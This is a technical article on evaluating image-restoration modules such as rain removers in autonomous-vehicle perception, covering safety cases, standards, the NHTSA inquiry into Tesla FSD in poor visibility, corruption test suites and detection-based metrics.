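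Vassilev and colleagues come closer by tying confidence to distance. They average the confidence of several detectors and require the average to exceed a threshold while the car is still farther from the object than its stopping distance. In their tests, mostly in a simulator, perception became less robust as distance to the object increased. A restorer can therefore contribute most at the far end of the band, and one that helps only with nearby pedestrians could raise AP without preventing any collisions.

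For the running example, the requirement might read as follows. In rain up to a stated rate, with the rain remover running, the tracker confirms any pedestrian in the car's path before the car comes within 23 m of her, and tracks her until the car has stopped, in all but a stated small share of encounters. A second requirement would limit how often the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

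The rain remover only produces images, so it can't meet or fail this requirement alone. Its own requirement is based on how much it changes the detector's performance. If the detector meets the requirement in drizzle but fails in heavy rain, the rain remover has to improve detection enough to meet it in heavy rain, without making detection worse in drizzle.

### The missing link between crash rates and detection scores

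The "stated small share" needs a basis. Manufacturers support the claim that a car is safe with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in such arguments. One published template it discusses includes sample claims that the vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles and that an object detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

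Their method, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills the gap with probabilities. It starts from an upper limit on the chance that a misperception causes a crash, and treats the limit as a budget to divide among hazards. Each hazard pairs a driving scenario with a pattern of misperceptions that could cause a crash in it, and contributes

P(scenario) · P(pattern | scenario) · P(crash | scenario and pattern)

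The perception component mainly affects the middle factor. ISCaP splits that factor by conditions that make misperception more likely, such as rain, darkness or crowds, and then relates the misperception pattern, which spans many frames, to a single-frame error rate. This rate counts only errors that belong to the pattern, so a missed car in a side street would not affect it. Rain needs care because, as Salay and colleagues note, poor visibility from precipitation is more likely when the road is also slippery. Bad frames therefore tend to occur in the same conditions as the bad rows of the braking table.

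Salay and colleagues analyzed one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a LiDAR detector running at 10 frames per second in a car with a top speed of 40 km/h. They found by calculation and simulation that an interruption in braking is most dangerous when it begins 19.65 m from the stopped car, where 0.48 s, or five frames, is enough to cause a crash. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses. The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 frames.

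Salay and colleagues then measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in the KITTI recordings. It missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. At these higher rates, if misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. They weighted the two probabilities by how common each kind of scene is, assumed one such approach every 500 m, and calculated a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

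At full speed the car travels 1.11 m per frame, so even this small bound would allow a crash about every 5,000 km, which is too often to release the car. The bound is an upper limit, not a prediction. Crowded scenes make up under 4% of the data but almost nine-tenths of the bound, largely because 67 frames are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The next step should therefore be to collect more crowded scenes before spending money on a better detector. A mean AP score would not have shown this.

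The weak point is the assumption of independence, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. If a detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a hundred were like that, the chance of the dangerous pattern would be at least 1%, a hundred times their combined figure. They suggest that errors caused by precipitation can be treated as independent, but that is less safe with a rain remover in the pipeline. If the network removes a thin, dark figure as though it were a rain streak, it will probably do so again in the next frame, because the two images are nearly the same.

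The same steps give a numerical requirement for the running example. If, to use invented figures, the car meets a pedestrian in this way in the rain once every 10,000 km, and the budget allows one resulting collision per 100 million km, then the pipeline could fail to confirm her in time in 1 encounter out of 10,000, even if every late confirmation led to a collision. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. ISCaP is attractive because single-frame error rates take far less data to measure, but relying on them makes the independence assumption very important.

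If the rain remover were replaced, most of the argument would still hold. The engineer would rerun the frame-level tests on the same raw recordings and recalculate the higher-level figures from the new error rates.

### How a weakness in a module becomes a failure

ISCaP helps determine how much error the vehicle can tolerate, while Burton's causal model describes where errors come from and what stops them. For example, a training set with few people in dark coats leaves a detector weak at finding them. Burton calls this weakness an insufficiency. It stays hidden until some input, the triggering condition, exposes it and the detector makes an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later steps don't compensate well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

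Burton draws the boundary of the machine-learning system around the model, its training data and design, and the processing that follows it. A restoration module comes before the model, so an engineer who uses this analysis has to widen the boundary to include it. The module can remove a triggering condition, such as rain streaks, before the image reaches the detector, but it can also create a new one, such as a kind of smear absent from the detector's training data. Each of the module's own insufficiencies needs an entry in the analysis that gives its cause, the inputs that expose it, and the later step that would catch the error.

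That last entry is often blank for missed objects. Burton says that false negatives may be harder to detect in post-processing than false positives and may also matter more for safety. If a restorer's artefact creates a false pedestrian for a single frame, a plausibility check can reject the detection because a real person would stay in view longer. If the restorer erases a real pedestrian, there may be no detection left to check, and the system needs another source, such as radar. Burton suggests it may be better to minimize misses and accept some sporadic false alarms. This is a reason for a rain remover to leave streaks in the image when they may not be rain.

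Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four kinds: measured failure rates, tests of specific weaknesses, measures that catch errors during operation, and design choices. No single kind is normally enough. Failure rates depend on how often each situation occurs on the road, and nobody knows that distribution exactly. The rarer the tolerated failure, the more precise the estimate has to be. Going from the evidence to the real failure rate always takes some "leap of faith", which the safety case aims to keep small. The paper outlines such an argument but gives no measured values for its pedestrian detector.

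One of the measures Burton lists is lower speed in bad weather, which can substitute for better perception. If heavy rain in the example keeps the detector from finding the pedestrian until she is 25 m away, the car has four frames to confirm her at 50 km/h. At about 36 km/h, it would again have 36 frames.

### What the standards and the law require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, and harm from foreseeable misuse. It applies if a rain remover erases a pedestrian with no fault in its hardware or code, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. According to Burton, ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets for each safety goal, which engineers can refine and allocate to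 subsystems such as perception. The backward calculation from the collision is one way to do this, but the manufacturer has to supply the numbers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue ahead of a full standard. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the standards that connect model-level errors with system-level failures and stress the safety-related parts of the input space. Both ISO documents are voluntary, so neither binds manufacturers unless a regulation or a contract refers to it.

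Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to road vehicles, trains or aircraft. These have their own product legislation, and the European Commission must take Article 15 and related provisions into account when it writes further rules under that legislation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies directly to AI in many medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028, so manufacturers should check the Act as amended.

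None of the three sets a performance level for a restoration module. They cover a rain remover only as part of a larger system, so the manufacturer has to derive the rain remover's requirement.

### Detecting degraded vision: the Tesla investigation

A requirement of this kind holds only under stated conditions, so the car or its driver must also be able to detect when those conditions no longer hold. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well Tesla's driver assistance does this.

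Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency's closing summary of that phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

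The evidence is better on how the failures happened than on how often they happened. Nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is examining whether FSD can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall, and is reviewing six more crashes that may be related.

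"Sufficient time" is a demanding requirement in the running example. Vassilev and colleagues give 0.5 to 2 seconds as the typical range of human reaction times. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react travels 28 m before braking and another 16 m while stopping, 44 m in all, but the pedestrian comes into view at 40 m. A warning triggered only once the detector has difficulty detecting her would come too late for that driver. Poor visibility itself has to trigger the warning, before anyone steps out.

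NHTSA has asked Tesla for the quantities that such a calculation needs. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, requests the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also requests the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognizes it, and the time from detection to the driver's alert. The letter largely excludes ordinary rain, because its definition of reduced visibility leaves out conditions that the vehicle can clear, and wipers can clear general rain.

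The letter also covers a change near the front of the pipeline, the closest thing in the case to a restoration module. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated degradation from glare. NHTSA asks for the test results and for Tesla to assess whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its degraded-vision software because of the change.

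With any restorer, if the software that monitors for poor visibility receives the restored image, a good-looking restoration can hide the degradation that the software is meant to report. It is safer to give that software the raw frame as well, and to retest it whenever the restorer changes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for the photon-counting tests and the details of each crash. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), an article about another Tesla crash on 13 October, described the investigation as still under way.

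## Choosing the noise and weather to test against

The requirement in the running example applies in rain up to a stated rate. Testing it requires images of such rain and of every other condition in which the rain remover will run. Recordings made in heavy rain are realistic but rare. As with training pairs, clear recordings can instead be corrupted synthetically, which is easy and repeatable and keeps their object labels valid. A corruption suite is a fixed collection of such degradations, each at several levels of severity.

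### What the suites contain

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collects 38 kinds of image corruption from 20 earlier sources. Several imitate sensor noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random error of the same typical size to every pixel, roughly as a camera's electronics do. Poisson noise comes from random variation in the number of photons each pixel collects. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%, so the noise is stronger relative to the signal in dark areas. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels bright or dark.

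Blur spreads each pixel over its neighbours, in a disc when the lens is out of focus or along a line when there is movement. JPEG compression leaves blocky artefacts. Fog lowers contrast and saturation, and dark splatters can simulate dirt on the lens.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a software library that applies these corruptions to recorded images or to a simulator's live camera feed. The library also adds moving effects. It overlays green-screen video clips of rain and snow on the scene, and simulates drops on the lens as particles that land, merge and slide out of view over many frames.

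LiDAR needs its own corruptions. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 3D-Corruptions-AD, a suite of 27 corruptions at five severities for LiDAR and cameras. Physical models simulate the effect of rain, snow and fog on the point cloud, while image filters add similar weather to the camera image. Other corruptions delete points, narrow the field of view, or displace a few points to simulate interference from a nearby LiDAR. Some disturb the alignment between LiDAR and camera. *Robo3D* (2023) also covers incomplete echoes, which can make a LiDAR miss a black car. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still reports results on the 27 corruptions.

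### What a severity level means

Severity level 3 in one test suite has little relation to level 3 in another. For PerturbationDrive, three people separately increased the strength of each static corruption until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive. PerturbationDrive sets the maximum just below that point and divides the range into five equal steps. This makes the test fair, because a person could still drive using any of the test images, but level 3 fog doesn't correspond to a particular visibility distance.

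*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a suite of ten camera and LiDAR corruptions, uses physical units for its weather. Its three fog levels represent visibility of about 300, 150 and 50 m, and its snow levels represent snowfall of about 5, 35 and 70 mm per hour.

Physical units let an engineer relate a level to the requirement. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance over which 5% of a beam of light gets through. In visibility V, the share of light that arrives from a distance d is then approximately

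t = e^(−3d/V)

which is the t of the haze model. For the pedestrian at 40 m, the three fog levels give t = 0.67, 0.45 and 0.09. The first two leave almost half of her contrast or more, and the third removes nine-tenths of it. If the detector copes at 150 m and fails at 50 m, its limit could be anywhere between. The engineer should add levels at, say, 100 m and 70 m, where t is 0.30 and 0.18.

When a car combines camera and LiDAR data, the test must also simulate the same weather for both sensors. 3D-Corruptions-AD sets LiDAR rain by rainfall rate and camera rain by a separate density setting, so the two may not match at a given severity level. Beemelmanns and colleagues use their LiDAR fog parameters to generate matching fog in the images.

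### What synthetic corruption leaves out

Test suites usually add noise to finished images. In a real camera, the noise arises at the sensor, and colour interpolation, sharpening and compression then spread it across neighbouring pixels. Averaging nine pixels with independent errors cuts the noise to a third, but if neighbouring errors resemble each other, it removes much less. A denoiser that scores well on synthetic Gaussian noise may therefore do worse on a car's camera.

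*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" to every pixel. It correlated the models' scores under 15 synthetic corruptions with their scores on real images of fog, night, rain and snow. All the models had trained on the same street scenes.

The correlation was 0.759 for the average over all corruptions and 0.867 for snow alone, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between synthetic brightness changes and real night. Synthetic frost, at 0.680, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. This is reasonable for ranking models, but performance in synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the differences between models in real fog. A good correlation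 also does not show that a model is safe in real weather, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly while one is 30 points lower than the other. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, so they also don't test the rain remover on the weather it is meant to handle.

Dong and colleagues found that detection results in synthetic weather were consistent with those in real weather. The match is weaker for cameras. On nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, the camera-only detector BEVFormer scored an mAP of 41.0 in real sunny scenes, 44.0 in real rainy scenes and 25.0 in synthetic rain. Rain is unlikely to have improved the camera's view, so the rainy scenes were probably easier for other reasons.

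### Conditions to add to a standard suite

Testing of a restoration module can start with single degradations at fixed levels, but it also needs to cover clean input, degradations the module wasn't trained on, mixtures of degradations, and severity that changes over time.

A car spends most of its time in dry weather, so a rain remover that is always on mostly processes clean images. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving, and the network raises recall by five percentage points in the rain but lowers it by one point in the dry. Recall over all driving then falls by 0.4 points, but a test on rainy images alone would show only the five-point gain.

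**Degradations absent from training.** *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reserves its 15 corruptions for the final test and provides four others for validation. Developers should not train on the 15 test corruptions. This rule is easy to break with restorers, because their training pairs often come from the same kind of simulator as the test images. The test set should include rain from a different simulator, real rain, and degradations absent from the restorer's training data, such as mud on the windscreen.

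Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration*, measured how much worse restorers perform on drone images under unfamiliar conditions. They built 43 conditions from eight basic degradations, combining up to four at a time, and held 22 conditions out of training. The best restorer averaged a PSNR of 27.67 dB on the conditions it had trained on and 18.62 dB on the others, which means about eight times the squared error. Part of the gap is due to difficulty, since only the held-out conditions include mixtures of four. But even among mixtures of two, PSNR fell from 26.88 dB on the trained conditions to 20.46 dB on the held-out ones. The held-out conditions were all new combinations of degradations seen in training, and many involved low light.

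Rain at night can bring streaks, darkness, blur and sensor noise at once. Yan and colleagues tested a detector without retraining it. Its mAP was 0.54 on clean images and 0.10 across the 43 degraded conditions. The best restorer raised the mAP on degraded images to only 0.25.

Testing every mixture soon becomes impractical. Eight degradations taken up to four at a time give 162 combinations, even before varying their severity. A complete grid is possible with fewer factors. Vassilev and colleagues combined five weather settings, at three levels each, with four degrees of occlusion, for a total of 972 simulated approaches to a stop sign. For one detector, confidence varied more as the fog thickened and the sun sank below the horizon. Changing one setting at a time could not have measured the combined effect of fog and sun position.

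The order in which software adds degradations also matters. *CoRE-UIR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies them in sequence to make the six compound conditions in its set of 108,000 drone image pairs. The sequence should match the order in which they arise, with the effects of the air first, then those of the lens, the sensor and compression. Suppose haze lets through a tenth of the light and the sensor noise is 2 grey levels. If the software adds the noise first, the haze shrinks it to 0.2, and a haze remover that divides by 0.1 brings it back to 2. In a real camera the noise comes after the haze, so the same haze remover raises it to 20. A test suite with the wrong order would make the module look far better than it is.

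### The order of removal

The order in which a pipeline applies its restoration modules can also affect the result. *DiTTo* (Choi and Oh, 2026) points out that brightening a dark image before denoising it can amplify the noise, and that removing fog before rain can change how the rain looks. The order would make no difference if both steps were linear operations applied evenly across the image. But trained denoisers are not linear, and they work best on the amounts of noise they saw in training. If a denoiser can handle up to 5 grey levels of noise and a dark frame has 2, brightening the frame eightfold first would raise the noise to 16, well above the denoiser's limit.

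Choi and Oh trained a vision-language model to identify the degradations in an image and call a specialized restorer for each in turn. When they left ordering out of the last stage of training, the average MUSIQ score, which measures image quality without a clean reference, fell from 69.40 to 66.17. They scored only image quality, so the best order for a detector could be different. An engineer should test the plausible orders with the detector attached, including on mixtures where one degradation is much stronger than the other.

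### Severity that changes over time

Many test suites corrupt each frame separately at a fixed level, but on the road, spray from a lorry can make a clear view nearly opaque in half a second (15 frames at 30 frames per second) before the wipers clear it. A restorer that combines several frames may then mix clear images with obscured ones.

Changes over time also affect the pattern of misses. Rain streaks that fall in new places in every frame tend to cause scattered misses, but a drop that covers the pedestrian for 15 frames can cause 15 misses in a row. The moving drops in PerturbationDrive can reproduce such a run, but a static corruption redrawn at random for each frame cannot. A useful test set would include sudden and gradual changes in severity, and repeated wiper strokes.

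### Why heavier snow raised the detection score

Real recordings include these effects but bring a different problem. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five LiDAR detectors of different designs on two sets of winter recordings and found that AP rose as the snow got heavier.

One dataset, WADS-3D, has 4,100 frames from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, with 30,104 labelled cars. For this dataset, Yang and Bos used detectors trained only on clear-weather KITTI data. The other dataset, CADC, has 7,000 frames from Ontario. Its LiDAR has 32 laser channels instead of 64, so they fine-tuned the detectors on half of the frames, with the snow filtered out, and tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

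To measure the snowfall in each frame, they ran a filter that finds isolated points, then one that finds weak reflections, and counted the points removed. The count ranged from 764 to 19,386 points per frame in WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 in CADC. They then sorted the frames into bins from light to heavy snow, each with a similar number of cars. AP increased with snowfall for all five detectors on WADS-3D, and it also rose on CADC, but less steadily.

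Yang and Bos next removed the snow points and ran the detectors again on the same frames. On WADS-3D, filtering improved AP by 6.72% on average, so the falling snow had been lowering it. On CADC, filtering barely improved AP. In both datasets, AP still rose from the light-snow bins to the heavy-snow bins after filtering, so the snow in the air could not have caused the rise.

The cause appears to be that cars in the heavier-snow frames returned more LiDAR points, and detectors miss fewer cars that have many points. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.820 in WADS-3D and 0.733 in CADC. These correlations are across bins, apparently ten and fifteen judging by the p-values, so their exact size is uncertain. Distance showed no significant trend in WADS-3D, so it is unlikely that the cars were simply closer. Snowfall itself had almost no influence in a model that predicted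 whether a detector would find a given car.

Yang and Bos offer two physical explanations for why cars gain points in snow. Settled snow makes a car larger, and it covers shiny paint, which reflects slanting pulses away from the sensor, with a surface that scatters them in all directions. A separate controlled study by the same researchers supports both explanations. Simulations that model only airborne snow omit both effects and typically show detection getting steadily worse. The result covers only cars, and pedestrians may not gain points in the same way.

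### Confounding and matched frames

Snowfall and points per car increased together, so comparing AP in light and heavy snow mixed the effects of both. Someone who looked only at AP by snow level might conclude that the detectors were robust to snow, or even that a snow filter was unnecessary. Dong and colleagues describe similar confounding in bad-weather datasets, which often come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data.

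Comparing results on the same frames with the filter on and off isolates the module's effect. Each car has the same distance, shape and coat of snow in both runs, so only the filtering differs. The 6.72% gain is therefore much better evidence for the effect of filtering than the trend across snow levels is for the effect of snow. The rain remover can also be tested this way on real rain, without a dry copy of the scene.

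The contrast between the two datasets is harder to explain. Yang and Bos suggest that the denser snow and finer LiDAR resolution in WADS-3D produced more clutter than the detectors could handle. But only the CADC detectors had been fine-tuned on local data, which could also explain the contrast. Fine-tuning the detectors on part of WADS-3D and repeating the comparison could separate the two explanations.

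An engineer can measure the effect of the weather itself by adding synthetic weather to clear frames, which gives exact pairs but omits effects such as settled snow. With real recordings, the engineer can compare objects of similar distance, size and visibility across weather conditions. Neither method is complete, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a large effect found by only one.

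### Reporting by condition

Many suites use an average as their summary score. Dong and colleagues average AP over every corruption and severity, and Beemelmanns and colleagues average the ratio of the corrupted score to the clean one. On the KITTI version of 3D-Corruptions-AD, the LiDAR detector PointPillars has a pedestrian AP of 51 on clean data and an average of 39 under corruption, but only 0.05 in fog.

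An average can also make a harmful module look useful. The table gives invented results for the running example, with 200 separate pedestrian encounters in each condition. Each percentage is the share of pedestrians whom the pipeline confirms in time to stop.

| Condition | Rain remover off | Rain remover on | 95% interval with it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 98% | 98% | 95–99% |
| Drizzle | 95% | 97% | 94–99% |
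| Heavy rain | 70% | 88% | 83–92% |
| Heavy rain at night | 60% | 78% | 72–83% |
| Drops on the windscreen | 75% | 55% | 48–62% |
| **Average** | **79.6%** | **83.2%** | |
| **Worst condition** | **60%** | **55%** | |

The average score rises by 3.6 points, even though the module makes the car miss another fifth of pedestrians when there are drops on the windscreen. Reporting the score for the worst condition reveals the problem. Agnihotri and colleagues summarized results by the lowest score across all corruptions, and found that it correlated slightly better with real-world performance than the average did. The lowest of many noisy results tends to be low partly by chance, so the engineer should repeat the test in the worst condition on fresh data.

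The intervals in the table assume that encounters are independent, but consecutive frames are not, since they show the same people on the same street. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), the source of the CADC frames, contains 7,000 frames from 75 drives on only three days, or about 93 frames per drive. If results within a drive had a correlation of 0.2, the 7,000 frames would provide only as much information as about 360 independent ones, and an interval that treated them all as independent would be more than four times too narrow.

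A practical solution is to resample whole drives. The engineer draws 75 drives at random from the 75, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in results with the module on and off. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. This interval can still be too narrow when many drives come from the same day and therefore the same snowstorm, so recording on more days helps more than adding frames from the same days.

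Results by condition can also set the limits of use. If the engineer tests several rain rates, they can set the "stated rate" in the requirement to the highest rate up to which the lower end of every interval still meets the requirement.

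## Measuring restoration with the detector attached

A table of results by condition is only as good as the score in its cells. Image scores are tempting because they need no object labels, but they are almost blind to small objects. Suppose a rain remover returns a perfect 1920 by 1080 frame except that it erases the pedestrian. As before, she occupies 20 by 50 pixels, and each of those 1,000 pixels is wrong by 60 grey levels. The frame has 2,073,600 pixels, so

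MSE = (1,000 · 60²) / 2,073,600 ≈ 1.74

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 1.74) ≈ 45.7 dB

A restorer that erases a pedestrian from an image can still score 45.7 dB PSNR, which is excellent given that the network of Zhang and colleagues, the best of eight in their comparison on synthetic drone images, averaged 30.67 dB. A restorer that keeps the pedestrian but leaves an imperceptible error of 1.3 grey levels at every pixel would get the same score.

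SSIM does little better. It commonly uses 11-by-11-pixel windows, and about 1,800 of the two million window positions touch the pedestrian. Even if SSIM were 0 at all of those positions and 1 everywhere else, the average for the frame would be 0.999.

### The comparison to run

Engineers who switch from PSNR to AP still have to choose which AP figures to compare. Rain, the restorer's artefacts and the detector's unfamiliarity with either can all lower AP, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The table gives a fuller comparison for the rain remover, using invented AP values. The frozen detector was trained on clean images and is not updated. Each retrained detector was trained on the type of image in its row.

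| Input to the detector | Frozen detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 60 |
| Rainy | 30 | 46 |
| Rainy, then restored | 48 | 50 |
| Clean, then restored | 58 | 57 (detector from the row above) |

In the frozen column, rain lowers the score of a detector unprepared for it from 60 to 30. Adding the rain remover to the finished pipeline and changing nothing else raises the score to 48.

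The retrained column shows that retraining on rainy images raises AP from 30 to 46 without a restorer, so more than half of the original loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with rain. Once each detector has adapted to its input, the restorer raises AP from 46 to 50, a gain of 4 points instead of 18. A detector that has never trained on restored images reaches 48 on them, 2 points lower than one that has.

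The last row tests the module when there is nothing to remove. A haze remover, for example, should leave the image unchanged on a clear day, when t is 1. Suppose a pale street leads the module to estimate t as 0.8, with L at 230. It then subtracts (1 − t)·L, or 46 grey levels, from every pixel. A pedestrian's dark coat at level 40 and the hedge behind it at level 25 both fall below zero, and the software clips them to black. This removes the contrast that showed the pedestrian's outline, and retraining cannot recover it from the restored frame. None of the detection studies described below reports this test.

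The retrained detectors must have the same scenes, labels and training time, or the difference between them may come from extra training. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different detectors. Three or more runs per cell would show how large that variation is.

AP can also hide a shift in confidence. If a restorer lowers the confidence of every detection by 0.1, AP stays the same, because it depends only on the ranking of the detections. But a car with a confidence threshold of 0.50 discards a pedestrian detection whose confidence drops from 0.55 to 0.45. The engineer should therefore report recall and false alarms at the car's own threshold alongside AP.

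### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction is the share of the lost AP that restoration wins back:

recovery fraction = (AP restored − AP degraded) / (AP clean − AP degraded)

A recovery fraction of 1 means the detector does as well on restored images as on clean ones, 0 means the restorer made no difference, and a negative value means it made detection worse. In the invented table, the frozen detector gives (48 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 60%, and the retrained detectors give (50 − 46) / (60 − 46), or 29%. The restoration module is the same in both calculations, so a recovery fraction means little without a note of how the detector was trained.

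The recovery fraction is unreliable when the degradation is mild. If drizzle lowers AP from 60 to 58 and the restored images score 59, the fraction is 50%. But if chance can move the restored score by a point, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The plain difference in AP is more informative in such cases.

The share of lost AP that a restorer recovers doesn't show whether the result is good enough. A restorer that raises AP from 10 to 40 when the clean score is 50 has recovered 75% of the loss, and so has one that raises it from 50 to 56 when the clean score is 58. Calculating this share also requires a clean version of each test scene, which recordings of real rain don't include.

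### Large gains on synthetic images

Zhang and colleagues measured a high recovery fraction for their restoration network, CoRE-UIR. They trained a small detector, YOLO11s, only on clean drone photographs, froze it, and tested it on 10,800 images with synthetic fog, rain, dust, darkness or blur. One image in six combined a weather effect with darkness or motion blur. The table compares CoRE-UIR with two earlier restorers at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

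| Input | Precision | Recall | mAP | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.4 | 52.8 | 57.4 | |
| Degraded | 54.5 | 28.3 | 28.4 | |
| Restored by MoCE-IR | 65.7 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 63% |
| Restored by BaryIR | 66.5 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 70% |
| Restored by CoRE-UIR | 67.8 | 47.1 | 50.4 | 76% |

Degradation cut recall almost in half, and CoRE-UIR recovered about three-quarters of the loss in both recall and precision. It also recovered 73.4% of the loss in a stricter mAP that averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. PSNR and mAP rank the three restorers in the same order, so choosing by PSNR would have selected the restorer with the highest mAP in this experiment.

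These conditions favour the restorer because the test images came from the same simulator as its training images, though from different scenes. CoRE-UIR first identifies the degradations present, and it found the exact set in 98.55% of the test images. In the 14 images where it recognized none of them, PSNR averaged only 17.7 dB. Zhang and colleagues also tried combinations of weather and defocus blur that were absent from training. PSNR averaged 23.4 dB on these, compared with 26.2 dB on the trained combinations, but they did not run the detector on the untrained combinations.

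The drone-image study by Yan and colleagues, which included larger mixtures and unfamiliar conditions, suggests what might have happened. Its mAP figures in the previous section give a recovery fraction of only 34%.

### Smaller gains in real rain

On 500 real degraded drone images, CoRE-UIR raised mAP from 37.2 to 41.7 with the same frozen detector. This 4.6-point gain is about a fifth of the 22-point gain on synthetic images. Different scenes may explain part of the gap, and the degradation in the real images hurt detection less to begin with. The real images have no clean versions, so the share of lost accuracy that restoration recovered is unknown.

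Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Modeling Matters*, found a gain of similar size in driving scenes. They ran the detector YOLOv6 on 2,496 real rainy scenes, both as recorded and after processing by each of five rain removers, including their own PW-FNet. The last column of the table gives each network's PSNR on SPA-Data, a separate set of real rain images with clean references.

| Input | Persons (AP) | Cars (AP) | Buses (AP) | mAP | PSNR on SPA-Data |
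|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.274 | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.304 | |
| IDT | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.294 | 0.319 | 47.35 dB |
| DRSformer | 0.284 | 0.371 | 0.297 | 0.317 | 48.54 dB |
| FADformer | 0.276 | 0.396 | 0.326 | 0.333 | 49.21 dB |
| NeRD-Rain | 0.290 | 0.405 | 0.317 | 0.337 | 49.58 dB |
| PW-FNet | 0.290 | 0.421 | 0.330 | 0.347 | 48.38 dB |

All five rain removers improved detection, but mostly of vehicles. PW-FNet raised AP by 0.065 for cars and 0.016 for persons, while FADformer raised it by 0.040 for cars and 0.002 for persons. An engineer who selects a rain remover by mAP could therefore choose one that does almost nothing for pedestrians. The scenes contain only 1,135 persons, against 7,332 cars, and the AP figures were published without confidence intervals, so even the 0.016 gain could be partly chance.

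PSNR predicts the mAP ranking poorly here. The version of PW-FNet in this test appears, from its parameter count, to be the smallest of three. It has the highest mAP, even though its PSNR is lower than NeRD-Rain's on SPA-Data and on all four synthetic rain datasets that Jiang and colleagues used. They also report an error that would matter for detection: on one synthetic dataset, rival networks mistook white straps on clothing for rain and removed them.

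The paper doesn't state which images YOLOv6 was trained on, so it is unclear whether the gain should count as a frozen-detector or a retrained-detector result. If few of those images showed rain, retraining the detector on rainy images might produce the same gain without a restorer.

*UDA-Restoration* makes a claim about perception without giving a figure to support it. Bibi and Kamal trained a restorer without clean versions of its real training images and reached 31.63 dB, equal to the best network they had trained on pairs of clean and degraded images. They then evaluated segmentation, which is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels both predicted and labelled as that class, divided by the number predicted or labelled as that class. The results are then averaged over classes. One segmentation network, U-Net, scored 0.649 on clean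 images, 0.526 in fog and 0.497 with blur.

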